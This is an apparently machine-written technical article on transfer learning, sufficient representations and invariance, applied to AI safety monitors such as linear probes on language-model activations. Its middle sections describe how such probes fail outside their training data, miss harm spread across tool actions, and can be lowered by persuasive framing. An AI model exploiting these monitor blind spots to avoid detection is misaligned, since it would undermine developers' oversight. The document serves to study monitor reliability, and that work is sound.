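# Shared Sufficient Representations: Transfer Between Tasks and Models, and Reliability Outside the Training Distribution

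## What is transferred, and what can change between training and use

Transfer learning methods use data from one set of problems to make better predictions on another. They are useful when data on the problem of interest are scarce and data on related problems are plentiful. For example, a cancer centre may have thousands of tumour records that pathologists have sorted by subtype, but know the later course of the disease for only a few dozen patients. Ge, Zhou and Huang (2025) use a similar case to motivate *Transfer Learning through Enhanced Sufficient Representation*. The subtype labels should help with prognosis, even though only the subtype problem is a classification.

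Many of these methods transfer a representation, which is a summary of the input that predictions can be based on. A representation is sufficient for a task if it keeps everything in the input that helps predict the answer. Transferring one is appealing in AI safety because developers train a system, or a monitor that watches it, on the data they have, and then rely on it for requests, jobs and model versions that the data did not include. If the old and new situations share a sufficient representation, reliability may carry over too, but this depends a good deal on what has changed between them.

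### Tasks, representations and heads

Supervised prediction starts from pairs of an input X and an answer Y. A predictor f maps inputs to guesses, and a loss function scores how bad each guess is. Training searches for an f with a small average loss on the training pairs. The aim is for its expected loss to be small on new pairs from the same distribution too. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) splits the predictor into two stages, f(x) = h(R(x)). The function R is the representation, and h is the head, which uses the output of R to make predictions for one particular task. In an image classifier, R might turn a million pixel values into a few hundred numbers, and h might turn those numbers into "cow" or "camel".

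A learner takes something from a source task, which has plentiful data, and uses it on a target task. *Bayesian Transfer Learning* (2023) notes that deep-learning papers often call the target task a "downstream task", and that the field has no standard technical definition of transfer learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019) gives a common scheme, in which a domain consists of a space of inputs and a distribution over them, and a task consists of a space of answers and a decision function. This scheme separates a change in the inputs from a change in what someone wants to know about them.

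Much of the statistical literature is about transferring parameters. A statistician fits coefficients on each source, assumes that the target's coefficients are close to them, and uses the few target cases to correct the difference. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, explain that the extra data reduce variance but that sources that do not match the target introduce bias. When the bias outweighs the gain, the source data make the target predictions worse, which is called negative transfer. Coefficients can also be transferred only between predictors of the same form, whereas a regression and a classifier can share a representation R and differ only in the head. Ge and colleagues want this flexibility.

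Their result is easy to misread because "model class" has two meanings. Statisticians mean the set of heads allowed for a task, such as all linear functions or all networks of a given size. People who work with language models may mean a set of related systems, such as the Llama-3.1-8B base model and the chat models that developers trained from it. "Predictor class" is a clearer name for the first, and "model family" for the second. Moving from source regressions to a target classifier changes the predictor class. The result gives no reason to expect that a classifier fitted to the internals of a Llama model will work on a Qwen model.

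### Changes in the inputs, the task and the model

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines test data as out-of-distribution when the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y differs from the one that produced the training data. This definition covers almost any change, so theorists work with narrower cases. Under covariate shift, the distribution of X changes but the distribution of Y given X stays fixed. Under label shift, the distribution of Y changes but the distribution of X given Y stays fixed.

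*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) illustrates label shift with disease: in an epidemic more people have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms as before. Suppose 90% of people with flu cough and 10% of people without it do. If 1% of patients have flu, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. If 10% have it, the probability is 50%. The correct prediction changes even though the rates of coughing with and without flu stay the same. Correcting for this is simple. Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* that label shift moves the log-odds of the answer by the same constant for every input, so the ranking of patients from least to most likely to have flu doesn't change.

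Real shifts often fit neither pattern. Cheng and colleagues give the example of medical records that contain both a patient's age and symptoms. Disease does not cause age, and symptoms do not cause disease, so it is not plausible that either conditional stays fixed for the whole record. The distribution of Y given X can also change, which *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (2025) calls posterior shift and singles out as particularly hard. This happens when a provider tightens its policy on hacking questions, because the same request then gets a different correct label.

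A change of task may alter the question but not the inputs, while a change of model alters neither. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) contrasts earlier work that kept the model fixed and changed the task with a study of four model families that keeps the task fixed and changes the model. The model change is the unusual case for statistical theory, because the request and the correct answer stay the same but the representation changes. The head was trained on the old model's representation R, and the new model computes a different function R′ of the same input. A developer who turns a chatbot into a tool-using agent on a newer base model changes the inputs, the question and the model at once.

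### Target labels, or none

A statistician with fifty labelled target cases can fit a new head, test whether the transferred representation helps, and drop it if it does not. The method of Ge and colleagues assumes such a small labelled target sample. Someone deploying a safety monitor may have no such sample, since the misuse that matters most may not have happened yet. Tamang and colleagues classify methods by the target data available: transfer learning uses labelled target data, domain adaptation uses target inputs without labels, and domain generalization uses no target data.

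Cheng and colleagues note that transfer without target labels is generally impossible without an assumption about how source and target are alike. Two worlds could have identical source data and target inputs but different correct yes-or-no answers for some of those inputs. Any learning procedure receives the same data in both worlds, so it makes the same predictions. Wherever the correct answers differ, it is wrong in one of the worlds, so its error rates in the two worlds add up to at least the share of target inputs whose answers differ. More source data cannot help, because it would be the same in both worlds. Transfer requires an assumption that rules out one of the worlds, and a theorem about transfer with labelled target data does not supply it.

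### Probes, steering directions and trained dispositions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one by a long vector of numbers, which successive layers update. These vectors, called activations, have between 3,584 and 5,120 coordinates in the base models that Tsatsos studied. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from the activations. A linear probe computes a score w·x + b from the activation vector x and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. In this case the activations are R(X), the probe is the head, and the predictor class is linear.

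Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best probes came close to the accuracy of language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google DeepMind has deployed probes of this type on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

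A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change what the model does. They often compute it by subtracting the mean activation over one set of prompts from the mean over another. The same difference can also serve as a crude probe.

The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of positive cases, so label shift does not change it. It is also computed without a threshold, but a deployed monitor needs one. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the XSTest test set, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

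A "safety-relevant property" can be something a monitor reads, such as whether a request is harmful, or a disposition that developers trained into the model, such as refusing harmful requests. A model may represent a request as harmful and still comply. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) treats a monitor's score as a mixture of a judgement about the request and the model's own plan to refuse. If the score mostly follows the plan, a persuasive framing that makes refusal less likely also lowers the score, and the monitor fails in the same cases as the model.

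### A monitor for harmful requests

In a hypothetical monitor of the kind Google DeepMind runs, three yes-or-no features of an interaction could affect the monitor's answer. Feature r1 is real harm, meaning that someone asks, explicitly or implicitly, for help with something harmful. Feature r2 is alarming wording. Feature r3 is harm that comes from a sequence of tool actions rather than any single message. The correct answer is "harmful" whenever r1 or r3 is present. In the source data, r1 and r2 always occur together, and r3 never occurs. The counts below are invented.

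| Kind of interaction | r1 | r2 | r3 | Source data | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 900 |
| Harmful, alarming wording | 1 | 1 | 0 | 500 | 20 |
| Benign, alarming wording | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Harmful, calm wording | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Harm spread over tool actions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

On the source data, a monitor that reads r1 and one that reads r2 both have an AUROC of 1. In deployment, the r1 monitor catches 30 of the 40 harmful cases and raises no false alarms, for an AUROC of 0.875. The r2 monitor catches 20 and raises 60 false alarms, for an AUROC of about 0.72. By the textbook definition this is covariate shift, since the correct answer given all three features stays the same. It is not covariate shift given r2 alone, because a request that the r2 monitor flags is always harmful in the source data but is harmful one time in four in deployment.

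Real probes do fail in this way. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious from benign prompts, and the probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A probe on Gemma-3-27b that scored 99.4% on this test detected none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a different dataset. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of benign prompts with violent vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Wang and colleagues infer that the probed representations mainly capture shallow patterns, but the evidence doesn't establish this. A representation could hold both r1 and r2, and if the training data never separated them, a probe could learn to use only r2.

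Tsatsos's results fit this reading. XSTest pairs benign and harmful prompts that share the same alarming words. Probes trained on it reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on kinds of prompt that were not in their training data, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, so the probes picked up something beyond vocabulary. However, they also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign.

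*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives a simple case for r3. An agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. Each step looks acceptable on its own, but together they leak data. In the paper's tests, a language model that judged one step at a time caught 53% of such violations, and a monitor that tracked the accumulated state caught 95%. The comparison overstates the second monitor's advantage because that monitor classifies steps by much the same rules that produced the labels.

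Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, looked for the distinction inside models. They compared pairs of interactions that had the same messages and final action and differed only in the tool's description, which made the action unsafe in one of them. The outputs of three guard models, which are separate models that label content as safe or unsafe, were no better than chance on these pairs. Yet a direction in the guards' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. That direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for openly harmful content, and neither could reliably replace the other. This supports treating r3 as a separate feature rather than a stronger form of r1, although an edited tool description is a narrower case than harm spread over many steps.

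### The argument in six premises

A shared representation might make a safety property that held on the source data also hold for the deployed model on the target task. The argument for this depends on every one of its premises.

1. Each source task has a sufficient representation. This is easy to grant, because the whole input is trivially sufficient for anything. The useful version asks for a representation much smaller than the input, and for a way to estimate it from finite data.

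2. One representation serves all the sources. Laying the separate representations side by side keeps everything each source needs, at the price of size. Finding something more compact requires the sources to have structure in common.

3. That representation is sufficient for the target. Ge and colleagues decline to assume this, and use labelled target data to add whatever is missing. In the monitor example it fails outright, since the source tasks give no reason to keep r3.

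4. The target's head can use the representation. Information may be present in a form that the permitted predictor class cannot extract. A linear probe on one layer, as Tsatsos notes, can miss what a model encodes non-linearly or spreads across layers.

5. The predictor keeps working on inputs that the sources did not cover. The support of a distribution is the region of inputs it can produce, and the source data in the example contain no benign request in alarming words. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) puts the general difficulty plainly: without assumptions about the shape of the function, source data help at a target point only if some of them lie near it. Kramár and colleagues ran into a practical version when probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones.

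6. The deployed model has the representation and acts on it. Tsatsos calls part of this the preserved-representation assumption: that a successor keeps its base model's representation of harmfulness closely enough for the old probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts. For a monitor that would do. A trained disposition requires more, because the model's behaviour must also depend on what it represents, and a model that encodes the harm in a request can still answer it.

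## Representations that keep everything a task needs

The first premise is that each source task has a sufficient representation much smaller than its input. Statisticians have worked on this for more than thirty years and call the problem sufficient dimension reduction.

### Sufficiency as conditional independence

A representation R is sufficient for predicting an answer Y from an input X if Y and X are independent given R(X), written

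Y ⫫ X | R(X).

*Deep Dimension Reduction for Supervised Representation Learning* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the equivalent condition that Y has the same distribution given R(X) as given X. Once R(X) is known, X therefore gives no further information about Y. If the head may be any function of R(X), the best prediction from R(X) is as good as the best prediction from X under any loss function.

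The condition covers the whole distribution of Y, not just its average. Suppose Y = X1 + X2·ε, where ε is standard normal noise independent of X. The average of Y depends only on X1, but X2 determines how far Y tends to fall from it. A representation that keeps only X1 gives the right average but the wrong uncertainty, so it is not sufficient. *Transformed sufficient dimension reduction* (2014) mentions the central mean subspace, a separate concept for linear summaries that only have to preserve the average.

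When Y is yes or no, the probability p(X) that Y is yes given X is always sufficient, because this single number determines the whole distribution of Y given X. It is also the smallest sufficient representation, since it can be computed from any other. With ten possible answers, nine probabilities are enough, because the tenth follows from the rest.

### When a unique smallest representation exists

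Most of the older theory deals with linear representations, in which R(X) consists of d weighted sums of the inputs. The information in these sums depends only on the subspace that their weight vectors span. For example, a head that receives X1 + X2 and X1 − X2 has the same information as one that receives X1 and X2. A subspace is called sufficient if the sums it defines are sufficient. If the intersection of all sufficient subspaces is itself sufficient, it is the unique smallest one, and statisticians call it the central subspace.

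The intersection is not always sufficient. If X2 always equals X1, just as alarming wording always accompanied real harm in the monitor's source data, either input can replace the other, so keeping one is enough. But the two axes meet only at the origin, so their intersection keeps neither input.

*Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Multimodal Predictor Objects* (Soale, 2026) gives an example with no smallest sufficient reduction, even though X1 and X2 are independent. The head receives a reduction of X = (X1, X2) along with all of a second predictor, Z. Let Z be a copy of X2, and let Y = X1 + Z + noise. Keeping X1 is sufficient, because the head can add Z to it. Keeping X1 + X2 is also sufficient, because it equals X1 + Z. Each choice keeps one dimension, but the two directions share only the origin, and keeping nothing of X is not sufficient, so there is no smallest reduction. The second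 predictor causes the problem, since for a head that sees only X, the ordinary central subspace exists and is the direction of X1 + X2.

A second example from Soale shows the danger of judging inputs one at a time. Let Y and Z be independent fair coin flips, and let X record whether they differ. Z alone carries no information about Y, but X and Z together determine Y. A statistician who reduced Z without regard to X would discard Z.

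*A general theory for nonlinear sufficient dimension reduction* (Lee, Li and Chiaromonte, 2013) describes a nonlinear representation R by the collection of yes-or-no questions about X that can be answered from R(X), called a σ-field, rather than by its coordinates. The paper proves that a unique smallest sufficient σ-field exists if the distributions of X given Y = y, for all values y, have densities with respect to one common reference measure. Every classification task meets this condition, because a finite set of distributions always has such a measure. The condition can fail when Y is an exact function of a continuous input, although a smallest representation may still exist.

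### Sliced inverse regression

Estimating the central subspace directly would mean modelling how Y varies over the whole input space, which is difficult with many inputs. Li (1991), in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, turned the regression round. The method looks at how the average of X varies with Y, and Y has only one dimension. It has six steps:

1. Standardise the inputs, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated.
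2. Sort the cases by Y and cut them into H slices.
3. Average the standardised inputs within each slice, which gives H mean vectors m₁, …, m_H.
4. Compute the matrix V = Σ pₕ mₕ mₕᵀ, where pₕ is the share of cases in slice h.
5. Take the eigenvectors of V with the largest eigenvalues. These are the directions in which the slice means differ most.
6. Convert these directions back to the original scale of the inputs.

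Suppose X is standard normal in two dimensions, so it needs no standardising, and Y = X1. Cutting the data at Y = 0 gives two slices. The mean of X1 is √(2/π), or about 0.80, in the upper slice and −0.80 in the lower, while the mean of X2 is zero in both. V then has 0.64 in its top-left entry and zeros elsewhere. Its only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is (1, 0), so the method recovers X1.

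Now let Y = X1². Y is never negative, so the cut has to move, for example to the median of Y, about 0.45. The lower slice contains the cases with X1 between −0.67 and 0.67, and the upper slice contains the rest. Both slices are symmetric about zero, so their means are zero, V is zero, and the method finds nothing. More slices or more data would not help, because every slice of X1² is symmetric.

| Answer | Slice | Mean of X1 | Variance of X1 | Mean of X2 | Variance of X2 |
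|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X1 | Y below 0 | −0.80 | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = X1 | Y above 0 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = X1² | Y below 0.45 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = X1² | Y above 0.45 | 0 | 1.86 | 0 | 1 |

The variance of X1 does change between the slices of X1². Cook and Weisberg (1991), in a comment on *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, use such changes in their sliced average variance estimate (SAVE). SAVE replaces V with the average over slices of (I − Vₕ)², where I is the identity matrix and Vₕ is the covariance matrix of the standardised inputs within slice h. In the example, this average is about 0.74 along the first axis and zero along the second, so SAVE recovers X1.

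Cook and Weisberg tested sliced inverse regression and SAVE on samples of 120 cases with Y = (μ + (X1 + X2)/√2)². At μ = 0, where the relationship is symmetric, sliced inverse regression chose a direction 88 degrees from the true one, close to the maximum possible error of 90 degrees, while SAVE was off by less than one degree. At μ = 1 the errors were 4.2 and 1.3 degrees, respectively. At μ = 4, where the curve is close to a straight line over most of the data, sliced inverse regression was slightly better. Each figure comes from a single sample, so only the large differences mean much. The same weakness appeared in real data from an experiment on the yield of a cotton dye, where a plot against the first direction from sliced inverse regression had no clear pattern, but a plot against the first SAVE direction had an obvious curve.

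Later methods, such as directional regression, use both the means and the variances within slices (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Unified Distributed Estimation Framework for Sufficient Dimension Reduction Based on Conditional Moments*).

### The linearity condition

Sliced inverse regression also needs an assumption about the inputs. Let β be a matrix whose columns span the central subspace. The linearity condition requires the average of X given βᵀX to be a linear function of βᵀX. If this condition holds, every slice mean lies in the central subspace (in standardised coordinates), so with enough data the method will not add irrelevant directions, though it may miss some that matter.

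An example from Cook and Weisberg shows what happens otherwise. Let X1 be standard normal, let X2 = X1² + e with independent noise e of variance v, and let Y = X1. Only X1 matters for Y. But cases with extreme values of X1 also have high values of X2, so the slice means vary in both directions. After standardising, the two eigenvalues are 1 and 2/(2 + v) if the slices are narrow. With v = 18 the second is 0.1, and an analyst would probably ignore it. With v close to zero the two are almost equal, and the method returns a second direction that is not needed to predict Y.

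Normally distributed inputs satisfy the condition. Cook and Weisberg point out that requiring it for every possible β amounts to elliptical symmetry, where the contours of equal density are ellipses. This seems to exclude regressions with yes-or-no inputs, such as the three features in the monitor example, or with both an input and its square. However, Duan and Li (1991), in *Slicing Regression*, bound the bias and find that it is small when elliptical symmetry nearly holds. There is also an argument that the condition becomes mild when there are many inputs and the central subspace is small. Still, the condition restricts the distribution of X, which is awkward if the results are meant for use on another distribution.

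### Nonlinear representations

Linear summaries can also use more dimensions than necessary. *Transformed sufficient dimension reduction* gives an example in which a linear representation needs four dimensions but a nonlinear one needs only the single number X1 + X2² + X3³ + exp(X4). Linear representations are easier to interpret, though, because they use weights on the original inputs rather than an arbitrary function of them.

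Lee and colleagues generalise sliced inverse regression by replacing weighted sums with functions f(X). Their method looks for functions whose average varies strongly with Y relative to their own variance. When Y = X1², the function X1² qualifies because its average at each value of Y is Y. The method handles the symmetric case and does not need the linearity condition.

Full recovery requires the representation to be complete, meaning that no non-constant function of it has the same average at every value of Y. *On Sharpened Convergence Rate of Generalized Sliced Inverse Regression* (2026) states the same requirement. Lee and colleagues prove that completeness holds for any regression of the form Y = h(X) + noise, where the noise is independent of X and has mean zero. Without completeness, their generalised sliced inverse regression returns only some of the functions of the smallest representation,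 and a generalised SAVE can return more of them. Both methods use matrices with a row and a column for every case, so they require a lot of computation on large datasets.

### Learning a sufficient representation with a neural network

Huang and colleagues instead train a neural network to compute R, and reward it for making R(X) depend on Y as strongly as possible. They measure dependence by distance covariance, which is large when pairs of cases that are far apart in R also tend to be far apart in Y. In squared form it is

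dCov²(R, Y) = E[|R − R′| |Y − Y′|] + E|R − R′| E|Y − Y′| − 2E[|R − R′| |Y − Y″|],

where (R′, Y′) and (R″, Y″) are two further cases drawn independently from the same distribution. If the averages are finite, the result is zero exactly when R and Y are independent. Ordinary covariance lacks this property. Suppose R is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y = R². The ordinary covariance is zero, but the formula gives 36/81 + 32/81 − 60/81 = 8/81, so distance covariance detects the symmetric relationship.

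Maximising dependence does not determine R uniquely. If R is sufficient, then so is T(R) for any one-to-one function T, such as doubling, rotating or cubing the coordinates, because T can be undone. Huang and colleagues narrow the choice by requiring R(X) to follow a standard normal distribution with independent coordinates. In two or more dimensions, only normal distributions have independent coordinates and stay the same under every rotation. A theorem on optimal transport guarantees that a suitable T exists when the original representation has a density and finite variance.

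The network therefore minimises

−dCov²(R(X), Y) + λ·D(R(X), N(0, I)),

where D measures how far the distribution of R(X) is from standard normal and λ sets the weight of that penalty. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), which analyses this objective, explains the normal reference as a simple target with independent coordinates. Ge and colleagues keep the distance covariance but use a simpler measure for D, the energy distance, because the adversarial training in the original method can converge badly.

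Fixing the distribution of R still does not make R unique, because rotating a standard normal vector gives another standard normal vector. Two training runs can produce representations with the same information in different coordinates, and a head fitted to one may fail on the other.

A more serious gap in the theory is that Huang and colleagues assume their measure of dependence never increases when R replaces X, and reaches its maximum exactly when R is sufficient. Mutual information, which measures dependence in bits, has these properties when it is finite, but distance covariance does not. For example, doubling R doubles dCov² without adding information. Fixing the distribution of R prevents this inflation but does not solve the problem. Suppose R is standard normal, Y = R, and T swaps the lower and upper halves of the distribution while keeping the order within each half. T(R) is still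 standard normal and still determines Y, but its distance covariance with Y is lower because values that were close together on either side of the median are now far apart. Equally sufficient representations can therefore score differently, and a high score does not prove sufficiency.

Huang and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the objective approaches its target value as the amount of data grows. They take this to mean that the representation is sufficient in the limit, but that conclusion depends on the assumption that fails. Ge and colleagues make the same assumption in their transfer method.

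The method works reasonably well in practice. In one simulation with 20 inputs and 10,000 cases, Huang and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the learned features and got an average prediction error of 0.127, compared with about 1.48 for sliced inverse regression. An ordinary neural network trained to minimise squared error got 0.147 (standard error 0.028). Most of the improvement over sliced inverse regression in this test therefore seems to come from the nonlinear representation, and little from the special objective.

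### Stronger guarantees and their cost

*Deep Nonlinear Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaces distance covariance with the generalised martingale difference divergence, which measures how much the average of f(X) varies with Y. The method maximises this measure over mutually uncorrelated functions with variance 1. In slides with the same title, co-author Yu (2025) states the main guarantee, that every function in an optimal solution is a function of the smallest sufficient representation. This excludes irrelevant information but does not ensure that the solution keeps everything relevant, which matters more for a safety monitor.

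The slides also state that, with n cases and p inputs, the squared error shrinks roughly as n^(−2β/(p + 2β)), where β describes how smooth the functions are. Apart from a logarithmic factor, no method can guarantee a better rate for all functions of that smoothness. With p = 50 and β = 1, the exponent is −1/26, so halving the error bound takes 2²⁶ (about 67 million) times as much data. The bound covers the worst case, and functions with simpler structure can be much easier to learn.

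Simulations with 50 inputs are more encouraging, though uneven. Yu measures how closely the learned predictor matched the true one with distance correlation, which is distance covariance rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For the answer (X1 + X2)² log(X1² + X2² + 0.001) plus noise, with normal inputs, the best of six variants scored 0.38 with 1,000 cases and 0.90 with 5,000. An older method, generalised sliced inverse regression, scored 0.19 with 5,000 cases. But on a classification problem with normal inputs and 1,000 cases, the older method scored higher, 0.61 to 0.46.

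On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, Yu's criterion for choosing the number of dimensions gave nine, which is also the number of probabilities needed to describe ten possible answers. With all 60,000 training images, a logistic regression on the learned features was 99.1% accurate, and the same small network trained directly as a classifier was 98.8% accurate. With a larger network, both approaches reached 99.6%. Ordinary classifier training can evidently produce a representation about as useful as Yu's features for the task the network was trained on.

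### One answer and one distribution

A representation that is sufficient for one task may lack information that another task needs. Suppose the task is to predict whether a request is harmful, and the text always determines the answer. The smallest sufficient representation is then p(X), the probability that request X is harmful, which is 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every other. If half of the harmful requests are about cyberattacks and half about biological weapons, p(X) is the same for both. A head that receives only p(X) will predict the type of harm correctly only half the time, however much labelled data it is trained on. A larger sufficient representation might preserve the distinction, but the definition of sufficiency doesn't require it to.

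Sufficiency carries over in the opposite direction, from a detailed task to a coarser one. A representation that is sufficient for "which harm, if any?" is also sufficient for "is this request harmful?", because the answer to the first question determines the answer to the second. A developer who can choose the source labels therefore has a reason to prefer detailed ones, even if the monitor's first use needs only a yes or no.

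Sufficiency also depends on the distribution, but some changes in distribution preserve it. Under covariate shift that brings no new inputs, Y still depends on X only through R(X), so R remains sufficient. R also remains sufficient under label shift, as long as no new answers appear. For example, a summary of symptoms that is sufficient for diagnosing flu before an epidemic is still sufficient during it, and only the head has to change.

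A representation that is sufficient on the source data may not be sufficient on new inputs. Alarming wording was sufficient for predicting harm in the monitor's source data, but it stops being sufficient once the monitor receives a benign request in alarming words. A new policy on what counts as harmful can also make a representation insufficient, because it changes Y.

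## Invariance across sources and its conflict with sufficiency

The second premise of the argument is that one representation serves all the source tasks. Concatenating the sources' separate representations is enough for this, but many transfer methods also require the representation to be invariant, meaning that something about it stays the same across sources. Ge and colleagues want invariance in the hope that whatever stays the same across the sources will also stay the same on the target. Contrary to their claim, a representation that is both sufficient and invariant does not always exist. Explaining why requires distinguishing three conditions that researchers call "invariance".

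### Three meanings of invariance

Let S be the source that a case comes from, such as a hospital, a year or a dataset.

| Name | Condition | What stays the same in every source |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant representation | R(X) ⫫ S | How often each value of R(X) occurs |
| Invariant prediction | Y ⫫ S, given R(X) | How likely each answer is for a given value of R(X) |
| Class-conditional invariance | R(X) ⫫ S, given Y | How often each value of R(X) occurs among cases with a given answer |

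*An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) compares all three under the names independence, sufficiency and separation. Its "sufficiency" is invariant prediction, which requires that the source S, rather than the input X, add no information about Y once the representation is known.

The flu example shows that a representation can satisfy one of these conditions and fail others. Let the two sources be an ordinary year, when 1% of patients have flu, and an epidemic, when 10% do, and let R be whether the patient coughs. This is label shift, so class-conditional invariance holds. R is not an invariant representation, because about 11% of all patients cough in the ordinary year and 18% in the epidemic. Invariant prediction also fails, since a coughing patient is much more likely to have flu in the epidemic.

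Researchers sometimes conflate these conditions. Ge and colleagues define invariance as R(X) having the same distribution in every source, but one work they cite in support, *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), is about invariant prediction.

### Why a sufficient representation may have to vary

Suppose Y = X + standard normal noise in two sources. X follows N(0, 1) in the first and N(5, 1) in the second. This is ordinary covariate shift, and the same head (predict Y = X) is best in both.

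Y has a different mean for each value of X, so a sufficient R must take a different value for each value of X (apart from a set of probability zero). Such an R is invertible, so if R(X) had the same distribution in both sources, X would too. But X has mean 0 in one source and mean 5 in the other, so no sufficient representation is invariant.

This is a counterexample to Ge and colleagues' argument that a sufficient and invariant representation always exists because one can concatenate the sources' own sufficient representations. Here R(x) = x is sufficient for each source, and concatenating the two gives (x, x). The result is sufficient for both sources, but its mean is (0, 0) in one and (5, 5) in the other, so it is not invariant. Subtracting each source's own mean would remove the difference, but R would then be a different function in each source, and it would be unclear which one to use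 on the target.

Concatenation cannot help in other cases either. Suppose the sources have a smallest shared sufficient representation, meaning one that is a function of every other. If some shared sufficient representation has the same distribution in every source, then so does the smallest, because it is a function of that one. So only the smallest one needs checking, and if its distribution differs between sources, adding coordinates cannot fix that. The error does not invalidate the whole transfer method, which also adds a component learned from labelled target data.

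Some representations in the example have the same distribution in both sources, but they predict Y poorly. Let R(X) be the remainder after dividing X by 5. Adding 5 to X leaves the remainder unchanged, so R(X) has the same distribution in both sources. But for any given remainder, the average of Y is 5 higher in the second source. If a head is fitted to the first source, its predictions are therefore too low by 5 on average in the second. If it is fitted to equal numbers of cases from both, its predictions are off by 2.5 on average in each, which adds 6.25 to its squared error, compared with 1 from the noise.

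Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* that a loss of accuracy like this is unavoidable. With an invariant representation, the squared error on the pooled sources is at least ρ²·Var(Y), where ρ is the correlation between Y and a 0-or-1 label for the source. In the example, this lower bound is also 6.25.

There is still a reasonable case for invariant representations. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) explains that high-dimensional inputs often contain information that distinguishes the source from the target but does not help predict Y. The format of a hospital's records is an example. Discarding such information brings the distributions closer together without losing anything useful for predicting Y. Invariance conflicts with sufficiency when information that differs between the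 sources also helps predict Y.

### How alignment can hide a disagreement

Much of this work rests on a theorem that bounds the target error by the sum of three terms (plus an allowance for finite samples). These are the error on the source, a measure of the distance between the two distributions of R(X), and the smallest total error that a single head could achieve on source and target. Training can reduce the first two terms without target labels. Researchers usually assume that the third is small.

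*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that training can make the third term large. In its example, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the answer is yes above −1/2. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the answer is yes below 3/2. The rule "yes between −1/2 and 3/2" is perfect on both. If R adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs, both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, so they are perfectly aligned. But the answer is now yes above 1/2 in the source and below 1/2 in the target. Any prediction at a given point is right in one and wrong in the other, so a head's two error rates add up to 100%, and a head with no errors on the source is wrong on every target case.

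They also trained networks to recognise digits in one dataset (the source) while aligning its representations with those of another (the target). Accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, even though accuracy on the source kept rising. The ten digits occur in different proportions in the two datasets, and the theory predicts that alignment does harm in such cases. The curves fit this prediction but don't rule out other causes of the fall.

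### Different base rates

A yes-or-no example shows the problem with proportions. Suppose 50% of requests are harmful in one source and 10% in the other, and a single classifier uses an invariant representation. Because R(X) has the same distribution in both sources, the classifier flags the same share q of requests in each. Its error rate is at least |q − 50%| in the first source and at least |q − 10%| in the second, so the two rates sum to at least 40 percentage points. If the classifier is perfect on the first source, it flags half of the requests in the second, and false alarms make up at least 40% of all requests there.

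The 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues gives a more general bound that covers imperfect alignment. When the answers' distributions differ by more than the representations' do, the two error rates add up to at least

½ (d_Y − d_R)²,

where d_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distributions of the answers in the two sources (a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 1) and d_R is the same distance for the representations. The bound rises as d_R shrinks. It is loose, as they acknowledge. With base rates of 50% and 10% and exact invariance it guarantees only about 7 points of error, while the simple counting argument gives 40.

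The 2022 paper by Zhao and colleagues measures the cost in bits. If X determines both the answer and the source, then the most information about Y that an invariant representation can keep is

H(Y) − Δ·H(S),

where H is entropy and Δ is the difference between the base rates. With two sources of equal size, this is 0.88 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.48 bits, so invariance costs almost half of the information.

A representation with three values achieves this maximum. It correctly marks 10% of the requests in each source as harmful and 50% as benign. The remaining 40% get the value "unclear". These are all harmful in the first source and all benign in the second, so a head that receives only R can do no better than guess on them.

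The loss is smaller when one source is much larger than the other. If 90% of the cases come from one source, it falls from 0.4 to about 0.19 bits, because a head can predict correctly on the large source and make its errors on the small one. This reduction doesn't help users whose requests resemble the small source.

Ge and colleagues allow each source its own head, so differences in base rates alone do not contradict them. These differences matter when the same head must be used everywhere, as with a deployed monitor that has a single threshold.

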